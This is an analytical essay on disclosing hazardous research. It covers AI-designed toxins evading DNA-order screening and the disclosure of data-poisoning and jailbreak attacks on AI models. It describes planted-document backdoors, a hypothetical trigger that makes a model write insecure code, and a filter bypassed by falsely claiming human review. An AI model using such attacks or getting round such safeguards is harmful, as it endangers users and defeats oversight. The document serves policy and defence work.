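Scientists who design a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Many of these companies check each customer and screen each order with software that looks for similarities to known toxins and other dangerous proteins. In October 2023, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found a weakness in that software while preparing a case study for a workshop. Publicly downloadable AI design tools could propose altered versions of a toxin that might still work but that the software did not recognize.

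Horvitz recalls on a Microsoft Research podcast that, to test the problem, he approached the chief executive of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer, who put him in touch with James Diggans, the head of its biosecurity programme. Twist and another large producer, Integrated DNA Technologies, ran thousands of altered versions of ricin, a well-known poison, through their screening, which flagged almost none of them.

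The researchers then shared their paper with a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, told them they probably would not want to distribute it, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The researchers followed this informal advice.

Over the next ten months Microsoft worked in confidence with DNA manufacturers, makers of screening software, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the team copied the way security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until a patch is ready. The team and its partners tested the screening tools, updated them and tested them again. They could also reach the rest of the industry through Diggans, who chairs the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, in which more than 40 companies and organisations from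 ten countries agree on screening practices.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Wittmann and Horvitz write up the weakness and begin warning people privately |
| Late 2023 to 2024 | Ten months of confidential work on patches |
| December 2024 | The team releases a preprint, a paper that has not yet been through peer review |
| 2 October 2025 | Science publishes the peer-reviewed paper |
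| July 2026 | Members of the team publish a follow-up test of the patched tools |

*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* came out as a preprint about fourteen months after the discovery. Microsoft calls this a two-year confidential project, but fourteen months is the better figure for the disclosure window, and it is still about twice as long as Project Zero's longest wait. The team waited until protective measures were in place and widely adopted rather than setting a date. This approach worked because the people with the fix were cooperating.

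### How well the patches worked

The patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, according to GlobalSpec, a trade publication. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, the team's summary of the Science paper, the tools improved at detecting altered proteins that were more likely to work like the originals. These are the ones that matter, because an altered toxin that no longer works is harmless.

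The figure measures how often the software recognises a design, not how dangerous the missed designs are. The researchers only used computers to predict which proteins would work, and did not make the toxins. This kept the study safe but left open how many of the designs would have harmed anyone. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins as substitutes, and its results suggest that the design tools tested may not be able to disguise a protein from patched software while keeping it working.

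*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reports a more determined attempt to get past the four patched tools. Two of them held up without further changes, and the other two did better after upgrades. This is good evidence that the private period produced a defence that lasted, at least for a while, and it comes from a harder test than the one the tools were patched to pass. The evidence is weaker, however, because the people who ran the test had also helped to build the defence.

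The authors do not expect the patches to last. As design tools improve, software that looks for resemblance to known proteins will catch less, and screeners will need ways to predict what an unfamiliar protein does. Nobody has such a system ready for everyday use. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre when the Science paper came out called the same problem a significant challenge for the future. How long the patches remain useful depends on how fast AI progresses.

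### Who gets to see the rest

The Science paper explained the weakness and the repair, but the team still had to decide how much of its data and code to release. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything public so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted to withhold some of the material.

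The team chose tiered access, which means publishing a finding in general terms and releasing the sensitive details only to vetted people. It gave the job of managing access to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. The material is sorted by hazard, from low-risk summaries, through sensitive technical data, to the software itself. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist with a relevant project. Approved applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise not to pass it on.

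The rules also allow IBBIS to make material public once the risk has fallen, and to hand its role to another trusted organisation if it closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running permanently. The journal Science accepted the arrangement, and as far as Microsoft knows, this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. Wittmann and colleagues used the same arrangement for the data from their 2026 follow-up.

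In the H5N1 case, US officials had no system for sharing the details only with qualified readers, so the choice in March 2012 was between publishing them for everyone and keeping them from the flu researchers who could have used them. An editor who knows that qualified readers can still get the details has less reason to insist on printing them.

Microsoft described the scheme when it was new, so its account cannot show how well the committee tells real researchers from impostors or how long an honest applicant waits. IBBIS is not completely independent of the team, because its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, co-wrote the paper and Microsoft pays for the scheme. These ties matter little when the committee decides whether to admit a stranger, but they would matter more if someone wanted the data to challenge the team's results.

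Withholding the files is also a weaker barrier than it sounds, because the team found the weakness using tools that anyone can download. A skilled person who read the published paper might be able to repeat much of the work without the files, so withholding them mainly takes away a shortcut. After the patches, a shortcut to beating the old software is much less useful. The window and the withholding therefore supported each other, because the team published the general finding when most screeners could already cope with it and kept back the parts that would have been most useful against any that could not.

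### Keeping dangerous data away from AI models

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, Science, 2026) proposes sorting the biological data that AI models learn from into Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter controls on data that could teach a model dangerous abilities. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the idea. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the proposal is modeled on how institutions handle sensitive health records, and it would keep most biological data open, protecting only a narrow band that materially increases the potential for misuse.

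The proposal would keep accurate but dangerous data out of training, whereas a defence against poisoning keeps out data that an attacker has planted. Both depend on developers knowing where their training data came from.

One objection is that the controls could slow scientists down in an emergency. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia scientist who admires the proposal asks how the levels would have worked early in the pandemic, when researchers around the world needed data on a new virus quickly. The levels would need an emergency route that grants access within hours, and the people running it would have to decide when a virus is so new that almost everyone studying it needs the data.

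Politics may be a bigger obstacle in the United States. Axios notes that the proposal came while the Trump administration was urging AI developers to move fast, and that the White House's Genesis Mission aims to train AI systems on massive scientific datasets. A rule withholding even a small part of the data from that effort would need support from officials whose main goal is speed.

The controls also come too late for data that is already public, since developers and researchers have copies. They would work best for data that laboratories have not yet produced, which again moves the decision from publication to an earlier stage. A related framework from NTI/bio, the biological programme of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, would manage who can use AI tools for biology. That could still help when the data is already public, provided the owner of a tool has not released the tool for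 anyone to download.

### What would work for attacks on training

Tiered access suits attacks on AI training well when the sensitive part is a file. A joint team could deposit poisoned models, or a dataset like the one the 2025 poisoning team withheld, with an organisation such as IBBIS, which would give access to people building detectors. At present, a team must either release such files to everyone or keep them to itself.

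Tiered access fails when the sensitive part is a fact. The 2025 team's most important finding, that a few hundred documents can be enough for an attack, fits in a sentence. An approved reader can repeat it without copying any files, and nobody could later prove where it came from. Tiers can protect the materials for an attack, but teams still have to decide whether to reveal that the attack works.

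Outside review would also work for research on AI training attacks, and the H5N1 case suggests it should happen early. The board first saw the papers when the experiments were finished, the press had reported the main result and two journals were waiting. Pretraining experiments are expensive and take planning, so a joint team could show outside reviewers its design before starting and agree with them on what to release if the attack succeeds. It could also follow the American rule on unexpected results and return to the reviewers promptly if a backdoor proves more dangerous or durable than expected. The reviewers would not always agree, as the 12–6 vote shows, but they would have no paper of their own at stake.

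The protein team's most valuable advantage would be much harder to reproduce in AI training. Alexanian said on the Microsoft Research podcast that a biological threat can do no harm until somebody physically makes it. For many would-be attackers, that means ordering DNA, so a modest number of manufacturers can inspect a large share of the orders, each of which comes with a customer's name. Someone who tries to disguise a toxin risks exposure with every failed attempt. A poisoned web page, by contrast, is already in its final form when an attacker posts it. The attacker need not give a name to the developer who later trains on the page, and loses very little if a filter removes it.

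The difference is smaller if we count only the organisations to warn. The gene synthesis consortium has more than 40 members, and a few dozen developers train most of the large AI models. But Microsoft could give the DNA companies something to install, and competitors in the consortium already worked together on security.

A government that copied the American funding ban could not expect it to cover most of this research, because AI companies mostly pay for their own training runs. Federal agencies can set terms for pathogen research because they fund so much of it. Even in biology, the July 2026 policy leaves private laboratories to a working group that will consider further rules. A state institute can attach conditions to the staff or computing power it contributes to a joint study, but a company that dislikes those conditions can run the experiment alone.

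## Who decides what a joint team publishes?

No public document gives anyone the final say over a joint team's paper. Governments have published several of their agreements with AI companies, and none contains a clause on who approves publications. Each organisation on a team can probably veto the joint version by withholding its name and confidential material, but this is an inference. In the clearest reported case of someone using a final say, White House officials told a US government institute to stop publishing.

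### What the agreements contain

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so a minister signs the agreements that cover its work with companies. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic and AISI continue their research on what AI systems can do and how secure they are. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) raises the possibility of a programme for sharing technical information with AISI. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), Google DeepMind promises AISI priority access to its most advanced models, and the two plan joint security research.

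All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. The one with Google DeepMind lasts 36 months, until about the end of 2028. It has a rule for handling personal data but none for research findings. The Australian Government's (2026) memorandum with Anthropic similarly provides for technical exchanges but has no legal effect and no clause on publication.

The British memoranda allow for separate binding agreements, which may well contain confidentiality terms. Anthropic refers to its "respective agreements" with AISI and CAISI, under which it gave government testers internal documents and lists of known weaknesses. A company is very unlikely to share such material without a written promise of secrecy, but nobody has published the terms.

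Google DeepMind and AISI have a separate memorandum for research. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists joint reports and publications among its terms, along with access to the company's proprietary models, data and ideas. AISI's own announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, also mentions joint publications. Neither announcement explains who approves a joint report or what happens if one side objects. The first research topics include ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and the effects of AI on the economy, so the partners may not have had to consider publishing an attack yet.

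The American agreements are harder to judge because the government has released only announcements. The institute that later became CAISI announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Those agreements covered access to models before and after release, and joint research on risks. NIST says CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships by May 2026 to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work on methods for probing how AI systems fail or can be misused, which is fairly close to research on attacks.

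Government testers give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. A finding could therefore reach many officials before anyone discusses publishing it. If the work takes place in a classified setting, officials who control classified information can forbid publication, even by a company's researchers.

CAISI uses binding research contracts with some partners. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces one with a non-profit that makes software for analysing data while keeping it confidential. A CRADA, or cooperative research and development agreement, is a standard federal contract. American law allows an agency to exempt commercially valuable results of such work from public records requests for up to five years. There is no public sign that CAISI has a CRADA with a large AI developer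 for work on poisoning.

### Who cleared the 2025 study?

Souly and colleagues argued in their ethics statement that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks, which suggests that the thirteen authors at least took part in the decision. They did not describe any approval by their employers. Anthropic and AISI each announced the results, so both organisations must have agreed to publication at some level. Nobody has reported whether a DSIT official or a minister saw the paper before it was published. The authors put the paper online themselves, so no journal or conference had to accept it first.

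More is known about the flaws that government testers found in finished products. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute published a short post about this work and directed readers to the companies' own accounts for details. Anthropic reported, for example, that testers could get past one of its filters by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the text. Another attack led the company to redesign its safeguards. Anthropic also mentioned a recent attack that it was still using to improve its safeguards, but didn't give instructions for it.

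Anthropic was fairly frank about failures it could have kept quiet. But the companies chose what to tell the public about their own weaknesses, and outsiders have no list of the findings to check those accounts against.

### What AISI withholds

In February 2024, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its evaluation results and to restrict proprietary, sensitive or national security information (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It also keeps the details of its testing methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate a test.

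The rule is about evaluations of companies' models. The 2025 study shows that AISI does not treat almost every working attack as "sensitive", because AISI researchers helped publish nearly everything needed to repeat the gibberish attack. The word could be read that broadly if AISI applied the rule to research on attacks.

The AI Security Institute keeps strict internal secrecy. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff work in groups with named lists of members and see only the information they need. They use a code name for each main company and another for each test of an unreleased model. The institute also wrote that it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might bear on national security.

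That last problem arises before any decision about publication, because it concerns whether the company itself should learn every result. In a joint team, the company's researchers learn a result as soon as their government colleagues do. An institute that expects a sensitive result therefore has a reason to work alone, so published joint research may underrepresent the most dangerous findings.

Ministers could presumably overrule AISI, because it is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the government publishes the institute's report to improve transparency and public understanding. AISI's findings also go to companies, national security partners and other countries. There is no public case of DSIT blocking an AISI paper, though a blocked paper would probably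 leave no public trace.

### How the White House stopped CAISI's reports

In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article. The pause was to last while agencies carried out a new executive order. At the time, officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models for the government.

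The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but the reports did stop. In August, according to ABC News, Congress began asking why.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order, Executive Order 14409, treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order also moves decisions about sharing towards the intelligence agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA must create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Republican Senator Ted Budd described these provisions in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026).

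Budd accepted the need to protect critical systems and named data poisoning by foreign states as a threat. But in his letter he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and companies. He pointed to the center's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had helped American businesses avoid them.

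The reported pause applied to CAISI's reviews of models, and there is no evidence that it covers joint papers on poisoning. But officials who can stop a center's own reports can presumably also stop its staff from signing joint papers. They would find it harder to stop the rest of the team, because a company or a British institute could publish its own part of the work unless a contract or classification prevented it.

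The rules for the government's dealings with AI companies are partly secret as well. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A company invited to join a study with CAISI may therefore know terms that the study's readers don't.

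### What each party wants

A company has a reason to suppress findings that make its own product look unsafe, and to publish findings that make a rival's product look unsafe. The 2025 study included attacks on models made by OpenAI, Meta and EleutherAI, but none on a commercial Claude model, although Anthropic's researchers were on the team. An innocent explanation is that anyone could fine-tune the models the team chose, which made the experiments easier for others to repeat. Even so, the team could have explained how it picked its targets.

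The study's main result described a weakness that developers probably share, so it embarrassed no company in particular. That must have made it easier to agree on what to publish. Agreement would be much harder if a joint team planted a lasting backdoor in one member's best-selling model, but no such case is public.

Governments have mixed motives too. Ministers may want to show that an institute they fund gets results. Security officials may want to keep an attack from criminals and hostile states, or to use it themselves. An institute that relies on companies to grant access voluntarily also has a reason to stay on good terms with them, which may soften what it publishes even if nobody intends that.

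Researchers get credit for publishing, and more for publishing a striking result first. This incentive often usefully offsets their employers' caution, but it also rewards headlines like Anthropic's claim about models "of any size".

These motives are hard to detect from outside because each can pass for a legitimate reason. A company that wants to hide an embarrassing flaw can call it an information hazard, and an agency that wants to exploit one can cite national security, and either claim may be true. A team could make such claims easier to test by recording who objected to publication and why, and showing the record to a reviewer with no stake in the result.

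### Would an equities process apply?

The United States and Britain already have a procedure for one version of this conflict, called the equities process. Officials decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret so they can use it to break into an adversary's computers.

The White House published the current charter of the American process in 2017. Agencies submit flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. A board from about ten departments and agencies then considers each flaw, with the NSA as its secretariat. The CIA and the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, both have seats. Members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement and military operations, and against the effects on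 American companies and allies. The charter's starting point is that disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases.

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, described the British process in 2018. The default is also to disclose a flaw. Technical experts consider whether anyone can fix the flaw, how much the intelligence agencies need it and how exposed British users would be if it stayed secret. Harder cases go to a more senior board.

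No public document shows that either government has put an attack on AI training through its process. The American definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses in information systems, which could include a poisoned model. But the charter excludes the discovery that a system has no security features by design, and an official could argue that a model that learns from unchecked web pages is such a system. Under the charter, agreements with private partners may also limit what the government can disclose, so a confidentiality clause between CAISI and a company might matter more than the board's opinion.

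The board's usual questions would also fit poisoning badly. The board asks whether a vendor can issue a patch, but no vendor can issue one for poisoned web text. Offensive use would also be hard to confine to the target. An agency that planted pages to backdoor a foreign company's model would probably poison models at home too, since developers everywhere collect much of the same text. It could pick a trigger that only the target's users are likely to type, but it couldn't remove the pages from other developers' datasets.

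Joint work gives some protection against a government that wants to keep an attack for itself. Company researchers on the team know how the attack works, so their company can start defending its own models unless secrecy rules stop them from telling colleagues. Once the company does so, the government has much less to gain from keeping the attack secret. Competitors are less protected because they may not hear about the attack.

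AI models are finding so many software flaws that the American process is under pressure, and Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that it has to change. The government has set up Gold Eagle, an AI-powered programme for coordinating work on vulnerabilities. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts think the government has oversold it but expect it to help organisations decide what to patch first. A programme like this could alert the government to many unfixed flaws, which makes clear rules about using them more important.

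### The position of an outside evaluator

An independent evaluator may accept confidentiality in return for access to a company's systems, as Transluce's policy allows. The evaluator still writes its own conclusions, but the company can exclude from the report any facts it supplied in confidence.

On a joint team, the company has influence much earlier than it does with an outside evaluation. Its researchers help choose the question and the models to test, read every draft and co-author the paper. They bring knowledge an outsider would struggle to get. Their employer shares the credit, which gives it a reason to want the work published, whereas an outside evaluator can offer it little except criticism.

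A joint team is less independent than an outside evaluator. In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute argued that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators have no conflict of interest. That argument does not apply to papers the institute writes with a company. Readers have to judge those papers by their methods, which is easier when the team publishes enough for others to repeat the experiment.

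Outsiders who need no special access have the most freedom to decide what they publish. When AISI's own researchers studied the limits of defences for fine-tuning, they attacked a service that OpenAI sold to the public, so they did not need inside information. Researchers who study pretraining attacks have less of this freedom, because the developers who can best afford the experiments have an interest in the result.

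### What conferences can and cannot stop

Researchers usually submit this kind of work to a security or machine-learning conference, where ethics review has become common. The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading security conference, asks authors to discuss the ethics of their research and can reject a paper on ethical grounds. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, reviewers can refer a paper to separate ethics reviewers, who advise the organisers.

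These reviews come late. Carlini and colleagues' paper on poisoning web-scale datasets had been public for more than a year when they presented it at a conference, so the organisers could not have kept the attack secret by rejecting it. A conference mostly decides whether to endorse a paper. Journals had more influence over the bird flu papers because the authors waited for the journals before making their work public.

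Conferences can affect how researchers behave before publication, because researchers who expect questions about whom they warned have a reason to warn someone. In 2021 a team at the University of Minnesota withdrew a paper that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had already accepted. The team had sent deliberately flawed patches to Linux maintainers to see if they would notice, and the maintainers were furious. The episode resembled a poisoning experiment on people who had not agreed to it, and it helped persuade security conferences to examine ethics more closely.

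Conferences also push for openness. USENIX Security expects authors to share code and data unless they can justify withholding them. The 2025 poisoning team would have had a good reason to withhold its harmful fine-tuning data, but a weaker one to withhold the code for its gibberish attack.

### Should everyone have a veto?

The companies and the institutes both favour working together. Anthropic values governments' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence and likely attackers, and argues that partnerships work best when technical teams cooperate closely. AISI sees itself partly as a constructive partner to developers. Their case for cooperation is strong for finding and fixing flaws, and it also applies to deciding what to publish. A company knows what its own defences can handle, a government may know which attackers are looking for the method a paper would describe, and each can catch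 the other's mistakes.

Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House's new closeness to the American center could lead officials to alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry, ABC News reported. Others thought the closeness might bring the center more influence and money. Britain has a similar problem because AISI, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, depends on companies' goodwill, and a company can punish an unwelcome paper by offering less access next time.

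To illustrate the drawbacks of a veto with invented numbers, suppose a company, a state institute and a university each judge a finding independently. Each would approve a safe, useful finding 90% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. If each approves a finding with probability p, the team publishes it with probability 1 − (1 − p)³ when any one member may publish, 3p²(1 − p) + p³ when two must agree, and p³ when all three must agree.

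| Who must approve | Useful findings published | Dangerous findings published |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Any two | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Letting any member publish alone is risky. Requiring three approvals instead of two blocks another 2.7% of dangerous findings, but also another 24.3% of useful ones. If dangerous and useful findings are equally common, the third approval is worthwhile only when publishing a dangerous finding does more than nine times as much harm as publishing a useful one does good. That could easily be true of a recipe that could cause a disaster, but it probably isn't true of a result like the 2025 study's.

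A veto blocks more useful findings when a member acts out of self-interest. If the company approved only half of the useful findings, because the rest embarrassed it, a rule requiring all three members to agree would let through about 40% of them. The members' judgements are also not fully independent, because they discuss the paper with each other, which can correct an error or spread it.

A two-out-of-three vote does well in the table, but no company or government would let its partners vote to publish its trade secrets or classified information. Contracts between companies and universities often give the company a fixed period, commonly a month or two, to ask for the removal of confidential material, but no say over the conclusions. A joint team could adopt the same terms and have an outside reviewer judge claims that a detail is too dangerous to publish.

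The partners would have to agree on publication terms before they had a result. The AI Security Institute (AISI) already does something similar for evaluations. It says it writes and approves draft reports, including the main claims it expects to make, before it receives the model. No joint team has publicly set out its publication terms in this way, and a company could refuse to take part under such terms.

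## How can other developers be warned before publication?

A team that finds an attack on one developer's training has probably found a weakness in other developers' models too, so it may want to warn them before it publishes. It can write to each company or go through an industry group, a state institute, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Several of these channels nominally accept reports of data poisoning, but most were built for jailbreaks, and there is no public case of anyone using one to warn several developers about poisoned pretraining data.

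### What companies agree to receive

Writing to a company works only if somebody there reads such reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, chosen from product lists published by Gartner, a market analyst. They checked company websites, search engines and the platforms that host bug bounties, which are programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They found 168 policies and reviewed them by hand to see which AI flaws each company would accept reports about.

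The other 96 companies, or 36%, had no public channel for reporting a flaw. That share was only 8% among companies that provide large models, but 68% among makers of data-science and machine-learning platforms. The higher figure matters for poisoning because other organisations use those platforms to train models.

Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. Six accepted reports of data poisoning and one refused them, while three accepted reports of jailbreaks and eight refused them. Companies were more willing to accept poisoning reports, perhaps because poisoning resembles the tampering that security teams already handle, but the six that did are about 2% of the sample.

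Some of the other developers might accept a poisoning report anyway. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed AI flaws although its policy does not mention them, and Piao and colleagues could not see the terms of private programmes. But someone with an attack that affects thirty companies would have to guess, for each one, whether anyone would act on a report.

The reasons companies give for refusing jailbreak reports suggest how they might treat reports of poisoning. Google told researchers that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who types it, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason does not apply to a poisoned model, which can harm people who did nothing unusual, but the second does. OpenAI argued that weaknesses in models do not suit a bounty programme because nobody can fix them directly. A company that reasons this way could accept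 a report that someone had tampered with one of its own datasets, but refuse one about the gibberish attack.

Google relies instead on reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the buttons let them flag a particular answer but not explain the method that produced it. Even a developer with an address for reports may not reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

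### The agreement between six large developers

Some of the largest developers have their own private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in advanced models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists data poisoning as one of the weaknesses that members may share information about.

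Members of the Frontier Model Forum can use a warning they receive only for safety and security. This includes improving defences against data poisoning, testing models and repairing their own systems, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which limits how competitors may cooperate.

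There is little public evidence of how members use the channel. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety methods, and have used the agreement to develop test data on risky questions about biology and hacking. In May the Forum said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it has given no figures and no example involving poisoning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much members use the channel, which it could do without revealing any attack.

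The members had signed the agreement six months before the joint poisoning study came out, so Anthropic could have used it to warn five other large developers. These included OpenAI and Meta, whose models the team had attacked. Nobody has reported that Anthropic did so, though the exchange is confidential.

Only members can use the channel, so AISI, the Turing Institute and the universities on that team would have depended on Anthropic to send the warning. A team whose company is outside the Forum would need another way to warn developers. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies and to explore sharing with governments, but it still had six members in June 2026, when its director testified to Congress.

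A state institute could also pass on a warning. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director said that many developers already have voluntary channels to the US government, including to CAISI. AISI also works closely with several developers, which gives a joint team contacts that most university researchers lack. But the institutes' confidentiality terms are mostly secret, so it is unclear whether an institute may tell one company what it learned while working with another.

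Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government. A company lawyer who is unsure about either has reason to advise against sending a warning.

### Programmes designed for jailbreaks

In September 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested how companies could invite outsiders to report ways around a model's safeguards. Their post, *From bugs to bypasses*, adapts the practices of software disclosure. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the two agencies proposed principles for both bounty and disclosure programmes, drawing partly on AISI's experience of judging a contest to break AI agents.

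The two agencies wanted companies to define what counts as a successful attack and deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports. They also wanted reports to be easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique number, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work.

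Poisoning attacks are much harder to reproduce than jailbreaks, because an engineer can check a jailbreak by typing it into the model but must train a model on poisoned data to check a pretraining attack. A finder could help by showing that the attack works on a small model and sending that model with the report. The recipient could then at least confirm the backdoor before paying for a larger test.

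AISI and the NCSC left open how companies should handle an attack that transfers from one model to another, which is the main difficulty with a shared poisoning attack. They also didn't write their proposals with training in mind. In *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, Parsons (2026) quotes the post's examples of jailbreaks, hijacked agents and instructions hidden in material that a model reads, all of which target finished systems.

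Confidentiality terms can make the transfer problem worse. The agreement that OpenAI requires before it pays for weapons-related jailbreaks covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a researcher who signs this or Anthropic's similar agreement may be unable to tell a government about a weakness, or to warn a second company whose model shares it. They consider it legally ambiguous whether the researcher could warn the second company, but that ambiguity could be enough to keep a cautious researcher quiet.

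Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the main argument for such terms, that criminals could use a jailbreak published before the company had fixed it. Anthropic has also argued for well-paid reporting channels, since a researcher without one might sell a jailbreak on the black market. These are good reasons for an embargo and for paying researchers, but they do not explain why researchers should stay silent after the fix, or why they should not privately warn another company's security team. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that in practice the terms protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

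Anthropic's more open programme for cyber jailbreaks lets participants warn other companies. It pays nothing, and Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness to that pressure, not to any difference in how dangerous the findings are. If they are right, Anthropic could offer similar terms for other attacks, including poisoning, for which privately warning a competitor would be at least as useful.

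Companies are also developing common ways to rate jailbreaks, which would help recipients decide which warning to read first. Anthropic published a scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November 2026 the Forum proposed grading jailbreaks by the capabilities they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use. A scale for poisoning would need other measures, such as how many documents the attack requires and whether the backdoor survives later training.

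### One report for many developers

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in 2026, comes closest to a working system for warning many developers at once. The online form turns one description of a flaw into a standard file and can send it to AI companies, public databases of AI failures, and coordinators such as CERT/CC. The researchers consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Frontier Model Forum. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through the form.

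Suppose a university team trains a small model on web text that includes 300 planted pages. The model then writes insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain software library. The team has not tested any company's model, but suspects that many have the same weakness. Its report might look like this:

| Field | What the team enters | What happens or could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Has harm already occurred? | No | The team cannot be sure, since it has not seen other developers' data |
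| Could someone misuse the flaw? | Yes | With the first answer, this should make it a vulnerability report |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No | A "yes" would block the report and direct the team to the proper authorities |
| Contact details | A name and email address | The team may leave these out, but developers then cannot reply |
| Affected systems | Its own model and those it suspects | The names help determine who should receive the report |
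| Impact | Insecure code, which harms programmers and their users | The team rates the harm to individuals and to society separately |
| Description | What the planted pages did and how many it took | A summary may be enough for a first warning |
| Cause | Training data | Most outsiders would have to guess, but this team planted the pages |
| Access an attacker needs | The ability to put pages online | The attacker never has to use the model |
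| Evidence | Test results, and perhaps the recipe | Every recipient who gets the recipe could leak it |
| Publication plans | Yes, in 45 days | Developers know how long they have |

At the end, the team can download the file and send it privately, or select recipients and let FLARE-AI send it. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, a coordinator whose standard deadline is also 45 days. The team should not select the public incident databases until it is ready to publish, because they exist to make such reports public.

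The hardest field for this team to fill in is the list of affected systems. FLARE-AI suggests recipients mainly from the models named in a report, but whether a model is at risk depends on the data its developer used. Naming every large model would send some developers a warning they do not need, while naming only the team's own models would warn no other developers. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through shared training data. A future version of FLARE-AI could let a finder name a dataset or a source such as web crawls, and then notify developers who have registered an interest in it.

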